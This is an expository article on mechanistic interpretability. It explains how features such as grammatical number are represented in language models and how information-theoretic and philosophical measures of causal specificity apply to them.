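# Causal specificity of high-level features in neural networks

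## Describing a network's internal state by its features

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many stages of arithmetic. The numbers that govern each stage are set by training on examples, not by a programmer, so there is no documentation of what a given stage does. As the network processes an input, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers describe in short phrases such as "the subject of the sentence is plural", "the film review is favourable" or "the request is harmful". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Causal specificity is how finely, and how exclusively, changes in a cause determine changes in its effect. Here the cause is what such a description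 picks out, and the effect is the network's output.

### Layers, activation patterns and the residual stream

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) works through the arithmetic for Pythia-70m, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Like most current language models, Pythia-70m is a transformer.

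Take the prompt "The man I saw yesterday". The model splits it into five tokens and looks up a vector, an ordered list of 512 numbers, for each. Six layers then process the five vectors. A layer has two parts. The attention sublayer scores, for each token, how relevant the earlier tokens are, and mixes in information from the relevant ones; the multilayer perceptron works on each token's vector separately. Each part produces a fresh vector of 512 numbers, and the layer adds both to what was there before:

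r(new) = r(old) + O + m

Here r is the token's vector, O is the output of attention, and m is the output of the perceptron. Layers only add to r, so it is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each token has its own. After the last layer, for each word in the vocabulary, the model multiplies the final token's vector entry by entry with a stored vector for that word and sums the products. A higher sum means a higher probability for that word.

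An activation pattern is the vector of numbers that a layer holds while it processes one input. In Pythia-70m that can be the 512 numbers at one token after one layer. The position matters because the model predicts the verb from the vector at "yesterday", but the word that determines whether the verb should be singular is "man", three tokens back, and only attention can carry the information between them. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced this movement in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. At the first layer, the subject's grammatical number was encoded at the subject's own position, and by the last layer it had moved to the verb's. In between, it was spread over several positions, especially when another word in the sentence also indicated the subject's number.

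### Features and realisers

English puts "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Solinsky and Pakhomov found 1,700 nouns whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. With adjectives and clauses, these nouns form many thousands of subject phrases, such as "balloons", "my oldest friends" and "the men in the park". These three phrases produce different activation patterns, but all the patterns count as plural and should lead to "are".

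A coarse-graining map is a function F that specifies exactly what each activation pattern h counts as, in this example either singular or plural. The value it assigns is F(h). A feature is the coarse variable that takes these values, here grammatical number. Any pattern that gives the feature a particular value is a realiser of that value, so the patterns for "the men" and "the women" are both realisers of "plural". The feature can change only if the pattern does, but even large changes to the pattern can leave the feature the same.

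Researchers choose F, and a poor choice can lead them to miss a better one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple classifiers used its activation patterns to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone, and were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the same network's activation patterns rose to 99 per cent, at the fourth of seven layers, when researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

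In English, all plural phrases should lead to "are", but a model may break this rule. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), language models still struggle with agreement in complex sentences that people also find hard, which may mean that the models rely on narrower patterns than a general rule. Models can also get rare verbs wrong. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gave the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005, though Solinsky and Pakhomov saw no such errors among the verbs it was likely to produce.

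The experimenter must also choose which output to measure. "Is" and "are" help form the present progressive ("is running"), so a change that seems to affect number may instead affect tense. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore scored 367 verb pairs together. The is/are choice remains the simplest version of the example, and Hao and Linzen used it to test BERT.

### What carries a feature

The coarse-graining map must locate the feature in the vector. The easiest place to look is a single neuron, meaning one entry in the vector, because a researcher can check the entries one at a time. Neurons can be useful for this. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks which neurons control agreement in the larger model Pythia-1b and finds that a sparse circuit captures most of the behaviour. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron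 in an image classifier that takes high values for both lipstick and wild boars.

A network's neurons do not each have one meaning, partly because the network may have more features to store than neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) explains that a vector of n numbers can hold many more than n concepts if each concept is spread across many neurons and only a few concepts are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. The other reason is that the choice of coordinates is partly arbitrary. Where a network only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, an engineer could rotate every vector, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs, so the individual entries have no special status. The non-linear steps inside the perceptron do favour single neurons somewhat, but not enough to give each one a single meaning.

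The next candidate is a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the entries. The feature's value is how far a pattern lies along that direction. For a property without degrees, such as being plural, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this distance as the strength with which the network represents the property. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found one such direction for grammatical number in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. On the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", flipping a pattern to the opposite side along this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Their sum rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so some of the gain for "are" came from other words.

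The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version of the strong form "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Hardly anything could refute the weak form, and success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. Lee and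 colleagues list grammatical number among the features that researchers have found to be linear, at least in the last layer of Llama 2.

When one direction is not enough, researchers sometimes use a subspace, the set of all patterns that a few directions span. Hao and Linzen looked for a subspace for grammatical number with at most eight of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT originally predicted the right verb form 91.7 per cent of the time. After they pushed the layer 8 patterns at every position to the opposite side of the subspace, it predicted the wrong form 84.6 per cent of the time. They multiplied the eight coordinates by −4, a stronger push than the −1 that would produce a mirror image. The same push did not worsen BERT's predictions for words that have no grammatical number, whereas pushing along eight random dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8.

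The remaining candidates are the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activation patterns as short lists. Its encoder turns a pattern h into a much longer vector z and, in the version that Solinsky and Pakhomov used, keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder uses those k entries to rebuild an approximation of h. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and this approximation. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained some autoencoders with 8,192 units for Pythia's 512 numbers. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one thing a person can name.

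Pythia-70m has several "plural" units. One responds most to words for people ("women", "children"), another to objects ("balloons", "lamps"), and a third to words from art and religion ("poets", "saints"). Solinsky and Pakhomov took pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and moved a unit's value from one sentence to the other. The unit's strength is the share of the gap in verb preference that this closes. The table gives the strengths of units at the model's input for sentences like "The man that the dog sees".

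| Model | Plural units with strength of about 0.2 or more | Strongest unit, plural sentence made singular | Same unit, singular sentence made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Nearly all the input units that affected the verb took high values for plural nouns and low values for singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one exception, in Llama, across the three sentence types on which they compared the models. They conclude that all three models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. They also found that plurality is easier to remove than to add for most units in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama. The eight Pythia strengths add up to 3.6, so they cannot be separate shares of a single total, and the units must have overlapping effects.

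A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the units correspond to anything the network uses. These autoencoders captured 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in nearly every part of Pythia-70m, but they did about as well on an untrained copy of the model.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. Many authors use it for the carrier. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace, and in papers on sparse autoencoders the word refers to the units. It is safer to distinguish the coarse variable from its carrier, because a claim that grammatical number controls the verb can be true even when a claim about which part of the network carries number is false.

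### Causes and interventions

Only evidence about causes counts. Interventionism, a view in the philosophy of science that owes much to James Woodward, holds that X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y in some circumstances. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply this view to networks in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They define a direct cause more strictly, requiring that Y change while every other variable stays fixed. They also stress that the relation runs one way. For example, forcing the model to output "are" does not change the noun that came before it.

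An intervention on a network sets part of its internal state from outside and lets the rest of the computation continue. Joshi and colleagues write it do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the replacement pattern. Networks suit this method unusually well because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only that pattern. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect, which is the value of an output measure in the normal run minus its value in the altered run. In Schiffman's prompt about the key, flipping the number axis raises the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75, so the indirect effect on that probability is 0.06 − 0.75, or −0.69.

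The interventionist definition is easy to satisfy because "some circumstances" can include ones that arise only when a researcher creates them. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a unit in Pythia's fifth layer that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". By the definition, the unit is a cause of plural verbs. In ordinary runs, though, its value tracked the nearer noun ("dog") and not the subject ("man"), and the model did not use it to make the verb agree with the subject.

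A further difficulty arises only with coarse variables. Setting a feature to "plural" leaves open which of its thousands of realisers to put in. If they all have the same effect on the output, the choice doesn't matter and the feature can be used to control the network. If their effects differ, part of the control lies in details that the feature leaves out. Measures of causal specificity quantify how much of the output a person controls by knowing and setting only the feature. The amount depends on the output. Grammatical number might settle almost everything about the choice between "is" and "are" but very little about which verb comes next, because "men" and "balloons" are both plural and tend to take different verbs.

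Researchers have four main ways to test a feature. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict the feature's value from the network's activations. In ablation, they remove or overwrite the part of the state thought to carry the feature and see how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, they copy that part from one input's run into another's, say from "the men" into "the man", to see whether the verb becomes plural. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the activations to push the output towards a chosen result, such as plural verbs.

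## Measuring how specifically a cause controls its effect

The interventionist definition separates causes from non-causes but does not rank the causes. For example, striking a match and the oxygen around it are both causes of the flame. Similarly, to make messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copy of a gene, a cell needs both a stretch of DNA and RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies it. Yet biologists usually say that the DNA determines the mRNA's sequence. Philosophers of biology have developed measures that might justify singling out the DNA, and these measures also apply to features in a network.

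### Two senses of "specific"

Woodward (2010) distinguished two senses in which a cause can be specific. Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, calls the first the range of causal influence, meaning how many settings of the cause produce different effects. In Woodward's example of a radio, the tuning dial has a wide range because each position brings in a different station, whereas the on/off switch only gives sound or silence. Woodward's full definition also requires that a setting has the same effect each time, that few settings share an effect, and that most possible effects can be produced by some setting.

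In the second sense, a causal relationship is specific if the cause has only one effect and that effect has only one cause. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, repeats Woodward's example of smoking and lung cancer. This relationship is unspecific in both directions, since smoking has many other effects and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos. The example concerns whole variables, but Bourrat applies the same idea to the values of a single pair of variables. The relationship is then fully specific if each value of the cause leads to one value of the effect and each value of the effect comes from one value of the cause.

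Grammatical number is a switch with two values, so its range of influence is narrow however firmly it controls the verb. It can still be specific in the second sense. Setting it to "plural" should turn "runs" into "run", but not make the model write about sleeping instead of running. If an intervention changes both the verb's number and its meaning, the representation thought to carry the feature is less specific, even if every verb agrees with its subject.

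Some additional effects are legitimate. For example, a plural subject should also lead to "themselves" later in the sentence, and a verb like "disperse" suits "the men" better than "the man". An experimenter has to decide which effects belong to the feature before counting the rest as side effects.

### Entropy and mutual information

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure of specificity based on information theory. It starts from entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

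H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, describes it as the smallest expected number of yes/no questions needed to find out a variable's value. A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so its entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the possibilities will find the right one. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Finding out the result of a single toss still takes one question, but asking about long runs of tosses together can bring the average close to 0.47 questions per toss.

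The conditional entropy H(E|C) is the uncertainty about the effect E that remains once the value of the cause C is known. To get it, one calculates the entropy of E separately for each value of C and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that value. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E|C)

This quantity can be high even when C has no effect on E. Suppose a network stores grammatical number in two places, and later layers use only one of them. In ordinary runs the unused copy predicts the verb form perfectly, because both depend on the noun. The mutual information between the unused copy and the verb is high, but changing that copy does nothing. Griffiths and colleagues avoid this problem by setting C from outside, which they mark with a hat:

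I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

Suppose an experimenter sets a network's grammatical number feature to singular in half the runs and plural in the other half, and the network always responds with "is" for singular and "are" for plural. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the verb before learning the setting and none afterwards, so the mutual information between the setting and the verb is 1 bit. A two-valued feature cannot exceed 1 bit, because mutual information cannot be greater than the entropy of either variable. If a radio is on and its dial has eight equally likely positions, each for a different station, the mutual information between position and station is 3 bits.

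In a real network, other words can also take some of the probability, as they did in Schiffman's prompt about the key, both before and after the flip along the number axis. If the unaltered run represents the singular setting and the two settings are equally likely, the probabilities from the two runs give 0.49 bits when all other words count as a third outcome, and 0.70 bits when only "is" and "are" are included and their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The intervention is the same in both calculations, but only the lower figure takes into account the network's tendency to continue with some other word.

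Mutual information treats values only as labels. A network that produced "is" for every plural setting and "are" for every singular one would also score 1 bit, even though its grammar would be backwards. A high score therefore shows that the feature controls the output, but the experimenter has to check separately whether each setting produces the right output. Bourrat also warns that information theory is poorly suited to variables whose values have an order or a size. This matters when a feature is a direction in the activations, because activation patterns can lie different distances along it.

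Simoes (2024) describes earlier work with Dastani and van Ommen that brought this approach into interpretable machine learning. They defined two related quantities, causal entropy and causal information gain, and studied their connection to the total effect of one variable on another.

### Choosing the intervention distribution

Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is not well defined until someone sets the probability of each of its values. In an experiment, these probabilities form the intervention distribution. In the network whose verb always matches the number setting, if the experimenter chooses "plural" in 99 runs out of 100, the verb is almost always "are", and the measure falls from 1 bit to 0.08. The network works exactly as before, but its output varies less, so the feature has less variation to explain.

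One option is to use natural frequencies. The philosopher Kenneth Waters argued that classical genetics is about differences that actually occur in a population, so the actual distribution is the relevant one there. For grammatical number, this would be the proportions of singular and plural subjects in ordinary text. If a quarter of subjects were plural, perfect control of the verb form would amount to 0.81 bits. This is the right figure for measuring how much of the variation in normal output is due to the feature.

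The other obvious option is to make all values equally likely. This fits questions about potential control, because a person who can set the feature can choose "plural" as often as they like. Bourrat uses equal probabilities because they match Woodward's original idea best. But the result then depends on how the researcher divides the cause into values. Suppose someone splits "plural" into "plural people" and "plural things" and makes the three values equally likely. Two thirds of the runs are now plural, and the same perfect control over "is" and "are" measures 0.92 bits instead of 1.

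The measure also needs a distribution over the other causes. A radio's dial carries 3 bits about the sound when the radio is on and 0 when it is off, so it carries 1.5 bits on average if the radio is on half the time. Brett Calcott, one of the philosophers who developed the measure with Griffiths, prefers to hold the other causes fixed and compare the results across different backgrounds. Bourrat defends letting all the causes vary together. In a language model, the prompt is much like the radio's switch, since grammatical number can affect the verb form only where a verb could come next. An experiment that averages over every position in a text will therefore find less control than one that stops each prompt just before the verb.

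### DNA, splicing and biologically normal interventions

Griffiths and colleagues tried their measure on a simple model of how cells make mRNA. The model had four equally likely DNA sequences, each for a different mRNA, and a polymerase with two equally likely states, one in which the cell made mRNA and one in which it made none. DNA and polymerase each carried 1 bit of information about the result, so by this measure they were equally specific. The tie depends on the numbers in the model. Each doubling of the number of DNA sequences adds half a bit to DNA's figure, while polymerase stays at 1 bit.

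They also looked at alternative splicing. After copying a gene into RNA, a cell can cut out different segments and join the rest, so one gene can produce several different mRNAs. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, summarises their results for genes such as DSCAM that code for cell adhesion molecules, the surface proteins through which cells interact.

| Case | Splicing | DNA |
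|---|---|---|
| DSCAM in a fruit fly's brain: one sequence, 38,016 splice variants | 15.2 bits | 0 bits |
| Human versions of DSCAM: two genes with 3 variants each | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
| Vertebrate cell adhesion molecules: about 100 genes with about 150 variants each | 7.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

The zero in the first row arises because Griffiths and colleagues assumed that all the neurons in the fly's brain have the same DSCAM sequence, so DNA cannot explain any differences between them. It does not mean that the fly's DNA has no influence on its proteins.

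Weber accepts the formula but disputes the choice of variation. Griffiths and colleagues wanted to use the actual distribution of splice variants, but they had no data on it, so they treated all variants as equally likely. If a few variants are much more common than the rest, the true figures for splicing could be much lower. Weber's main objection is that actual frequencies differ so much between populations that systematic comparison is difficult, and better data would not change this.

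Counting every physically possible intervention can overstate how much control a cause has in practice. Cells translate mRNA into protein three bases at a time, using a nearly fixed code. An intervention that changed the code after every step would give the translation machinery as much control over the protein as the DNA has, but nothing in a living cell changes the code this way.

Weber therefore counts only biologically normal interventions, which are changes that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that allow the rest of the organism to keep functioning normally. A single-base mutation qualifies, but rewriting the code after every step does not.

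He then returns to the fly, where the enzymes that splice RNA recognise short marker sequences in it. If the enzymes changed to recognise different markers, they would be very unlikely to find a second usable set in the same RNA, and splicing would stop. Weber therefore argues that splicing has no potential variation beyond the 38,016 variants that already exist. DNA does have more, because it can mutate. Even eight freely varying bases would allow 65,536 sequences, or 16 bits if each made a different mRNA, which is more than splicing's 15.2 bits. Weber defends singling out DNA on these grounds.

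Weber holds the RNA sequence fixed and varies the splicing machinery. Evolution can add, repeat or rearrange the segments of a gene, which would create new splice variants, but he excludes these changes because they alter the RNA itself. This is a reasonable way to separate the two causes, though it limits how high splicing can score for specificity. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that a numerical estimate cannot settle the dispute until philosophers agree on which kind of variation is relevant.

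The same question arises for networks, where experimenters have even more freedom. A researcher can write any 512 numbers into a layer of Pythia-70m, including combinations that no text would produce. A counterpart of Weber's rule would allow only activation patterns that some real input could produce and that the later layers could process normally. Hao and Linzen's intervention, which multiplied BERT's number coordinates by −4, might break this rule. Researchers studying ordinary behaviour have good reason to adopt such a rule, but an engineer who only wants to control the output may not care about it.

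### Variation of information

Mutual information measures a cause's range of influence, but it can be the same for two causes that differ in one-to-one specificity. Bourrat gives the example of two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has four versions, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two versions, one of which gives resistance. If all versions are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But randomly swapping one version for another will change the outcome two times in three in the first strain and every time in the second.

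To capture this difference, Bourrat uses a quantity called variation of information:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect once the setting of the cause is known. It is above zero if the same setting sometimes has different effects. The second term is the uncertainty about the setting once the effect is known, which is above zero if different settings have the same effect. If both are zero, each setting goes with exactly one effect and each effect with exactly one setting, so a low score means high specificity. The first strain scores 1 bit, because knowing that a bacterium is resistant leaves two versions of the gene possible, and the second strain scores 0.

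The first strain would also score 0 if the researcher grouped its four versions into "resistant" and "not resistant". Bourrat keeps them separate because a comparison between strains should use the same kind of intervention in each, in this case one particular mutation. Similarly, when thousands of activation patterns all lead to "are", variation of information will be high if the cause is defined as the exact pattern, but can be zero if it is defined as grammatical number.

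Causes with more possible values tend to have higher scores, so Bourrat divides by the joint entropy, the uncertainty about cause and effect together. The result runs from 0, for a perfect one-to-one match, to 1, for no relationship. He applies this measure to the DNA and polymerase model, with different numbers of equally likely DNA sequences. The mutual information figures in the table follow from the same model.

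| DNA sequences | Mutual information, DNA | Mutual information, polymerase | Normalised variation, DNA | Normalised variation, polymerase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With eight possible DNA sequences, DNA has the wider range of influence, but polymerase is slightly more one-to-one. An observer who sees that there is no mRNA knows the polymerase's state but learns nothing about which of the eight sequences was present. Above about nine sequences, DNA scores higher on both measures.

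DNA scores poorly here mostly because the polymerase makes no mRNA half the time, and all eight sequences then have the same result. If the polymerase always worked, DNA would carry 3 bits and have a variation of information of 0. A ranking from this measure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the other causes varied.

Both measures are useful for grammatical number. Imagine a model that chooses among eight equally likely verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, so that there are 16 possible words. The number feature controls the form perfectly and has no influence on the choice of verb. The results depend on what the experimenter records:

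| Effect recorded | Mutual information | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| Verb form only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Exact word | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Choice of verb, ignoring its form | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The feature carries 1 bit about the exact word because it determines the verb's form. The 3 bits in the same row are the uncertainty about which of the eight verbs will appear, which a number feature need not reduce. The 0 in the last row is the best evidence that the feature does not affect which verb appears.

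Now suppose the plural setting also restricts the model to four of the eight verbs, while the singular setting still allows all eight. The feature controls the form as perfectly as before, so an experimenter who records only the form still measures 1 bit. But the feature now also carries 0.31 bits about the choice of verb, and the experimenter can detect this side effect only by recording the verb too.

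## When a coarse description controls as much as the full state

An experimenter can change a cell's DNA without changing its polymerase, but a researcher can't change a feature without changing the activation pattern that carries it. To make a network represent a sentence's subject as plural, for example, the researcher has to write in a particular pattern, which determines the feature's value. This is a single intervention that can be described finely, by the pattern, or coarsely, by the feature's value. The important question is how much control over the output the researcher loses by specifying only the feature's value. Philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether a mental state causes anything that the underlying brain state does not.

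### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that the best description of a cause includes only as much detail as matters to the effect. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both "the target was scarlet" and "the target was red" describe a cause, but Yablo preferred "red" because the exact shade made no difference.

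Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, quotes Yablo's exact definition, which compares a property with broader and narrower versions of itself. Being coloured is a broader version of being red, and being scarlet is a narrower one. A property is proportional to an effect if it passes two tests:

1. If a broader version had been present without the property itself, the effect would not have happened.
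2. If the property had been present without a given narrower version, the effect would still have happened.

Red passes both tests because the pigeon ignores blue targets and pecks at crimson ones. Scarlet fails the first test because the pigeon would also have pecked at a target of another shade of red.

Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree and applies it to variables. In 2010 he required a cause's description to give accurate information about when each value of the effect occurs, and no other information, so that different values of the cause go with different effects. Two objections changed his mind. Laura Franklin-Hall imagined a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable meets the condition perfectly, yet it gives no information about crimson or green. Shapiro and Sober described a numerical cause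 for which 3 and 22 both produce an effect of 6. This violates Woodward's condition, although there is nothing wrong with saying that the 3 caused the 6.

Woodward now says that, other things being equal, people should prefer causal claims that more fully show how a given effect depends on its causes. "Red or not red" is better than "scarlet or cyan" by this standard. But a variable with a separate value for every shade does equally well if it comes with a rule stating which shades make the pigeon peck, so the standard permits the coarse description without requiring it.

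Franklin-Hall also worried that a demand for completeness would favour lumping all causes together. If tickling the pigeon's chin also makes it peck, the most complete cause might be "a red target or a tickle". Woodward replies that an experimenter can vary the colour and the tickling independently, and can blindfold the pigeon to block the effect of the colour without blocking that of the tickling. A merged variable would hide these facts.

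A researcher could define a feature as "whatever makes the network produce 'are'", and it would control the choice of verb perfectly, but only by definition. A feature needs to be defined by something other than the output it is supposed to control, as grammatical number is by the rules of English grammar.

### Conditional irrelevance

A pigeon that pecks at red targets stops pecking when the target changes from scarlet to blue, so the exact shade matters. But changing the target from one shade of red to another has no effect. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. In a neural network, it means that some interventions on a feature change the output, and so do some interventions on the activation pattern, but once the feature's value is fixed, switching between activation patterns that realise that value makes no further difference.

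Controlling as much as the full state is a much stronger condition than having many realisers. Woodward's usual example is a gas. Describing its exact state takes six numbers for every molecule, three for position and three for momentum, and a vast number of such states have the same temperature. Almost all of them also have the same effect on large-scale properties such as pressure, so an engineer can ignore the individual molecules.

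Whether a coarse description controls as much as the full state depends on the effect in question. Woodward points out in *Downward Causation and Levels* that temperature and pressure are not enough to explain a gas's specific heat, which requires quantum mechanics. Likewise, the different network states that realise "plural" might all have the same effect on a verb's form but different effects on which verb is chosen.

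Complete irrelevance is a limiting case, and Woodward suggests several ways to relax it. A few realisers might be exceptions, or irrelevance might hold only for the values most likely to occur. The coarse variable might also account for most of the variation in the effect that the fine variable accounts for. Information theory can measure how much of that variation the coarse variable misses.

### Dividing control between a feature and its realisers

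Let H be the activation pattern and Y the output. The feature is F = t(H), where t is the coarse-graining map. (Earlier, F stood for the map itself.) H followed by brackets still means entropy. The experimenter always sets H by intervention, so the formulas omit the hat that marks one.

The full pattern's control over the output is

I(H; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|H)

Subtracting H(Y|F) and adding it back changes nothing:

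I(H; Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y|F)] + [H(Y|F) − H(Y|H)]

The first bracket is I(F; Y), the feature's control over the output. The second is the drop in uncertainty when a person who already knows the feature also learns the exact pattern. Because the pattern determines the feature, H(Y|H) is the same as H(Y|H, F), which makes the second bracket a conditional mutual information, I(H; Y|F). The result is

I(H; Y) = I(F; Y) + I(H; Y|F)

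The last term is the amount of control lost by specifying only the feature. It cannot be negative. If it is zero, the feature controls the output as much as the full pattern does.

Conditional irrelevance guarantees that the calculation gives zero. The converse can fail because the calculation includes only realisers to which the experimenter assigned nonzero probability, and an excluded realiser might behave differently.

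Suppose a layer can hold eight equally likely patterns, four plural and four singular. The network produces "are" for all four plural patterns and one singular pattern, and "is" for the other three. The exception could be "you", which takes "are" even when it refers to one person.

"Are" follows five of the eight patterns and "is" follows three, so the entropy of the output is 0.954 bits. The exact pattern always determines the output, so the full state carries all 0.954 bits. When the feature is plural, the output is certain. When the feature is singular, "is" has a probability of 3/4 and "are" of 1/4, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The feature is singular half the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.406 bits. The feature therefore carries the other 0.549 bits, or 57 per cent of the full state's control.

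The table shows the effect of changing how often the odd pattern occurs among the singular cases. Singular and plural remain equally likely, and the network is the same in every row.

| Odd pattern's share of singular cases | Full state | Feature | Feature's share of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 38% |
| 25% | 0.95 bits | 0.55 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 1.00 bits | 0.96 bits | 96% |

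A feature's specificity therefore depends on both the network and which realisers occur. If the exception is "you", the same model would probably score lower on chat messages than on encyclopedia articles, where "you" is rare. A high score on one set of sentences is weak evidence about another set with different realisers.

A grouping that captures all the control over one output can lose control over another. If a researcher grouped "you" with the plurals, the new feature would carry the full 0.954 bits, but it would no longer be grammatical number. It would also do worse with reflexive pronouns, since "you" goes with "yourself" when it refers to one person.

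### Ambiguous manipulations

Setting a feature leaves the choice of realiser open, so the same instruction can have very different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show this with an invented medical example. Total cholesterol is made up of two kinds, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each can be low or high. The total is medium when one is low and the other is high, so there are two ways to reach it:

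| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can lead to a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how a doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

A randomised trial of a drug that sets total cholesterol would give a single figure for the risk of heart disease, and the results would not show that another drug setting the same total could give a very different figure. In one example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall risk of heart disease is 0.48. Medium total cholesterol can mean either high HDL with low LDL or low HDL with high LDL. If a treatment produced these two combinations in the proportions already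 found in the population, the risk among treated patients would be 0.61. If it produced them equally often, the risk would be 0.45. One trial would suggest that medium cholesterol is worse than average and the other that it is slightly better, although both treatments set the total to the same level.

Spirtes and Scheines accept several answers to the question of what effect a medium level of total cholesterol has. They would let a researcher report the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the ways of reaching that total, or say that the available information does not settle the question. They consider a single figure misleading unless it comes with a warning that other figures are possible.

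They then change the numbers so that both kinds of medium cholesterol lead to a heart disease risk of 0.3. Setting total cholesterol to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease, because the risk is the same whichever kind results. But HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. The effect on that disease is still ambiguous, because medium total cholesterol is compatible with either level of HDL.

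For Woodward, a coarse variable is a cause only if it is determinate, meaning that all or almost all of its realisers have the same effect. He acknowledges that allowing exceptions reintroduces some ambiguity. In the network with eight patterns, an experimenter who sets the feature to singular by choosing a realiser at random gets "is" three times in four. Always using the pattern for "the man" gives "is" every time, while always using the pattern for "you" never does. Experimenters should therefore test several realisers of a feature and report which ones they used.

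### Effective information and causal emergence

Under the decomposition, a feature can at best match the full state. But the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) that a coarse description can carry more causal information than a fine one. He bases this claim on effective information, which is the mutual information between the state a system is set to and the state that follows, when the system is set to each of its states equally often.

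For a coarse description, the researcher sets each coarse state equally often, choosing with equal probability among the fine states that belong to it. When the coarse description has higher effective information than the fine one, Hoel calls the result causal emergence. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses this convention, applying equal weights at both levels.

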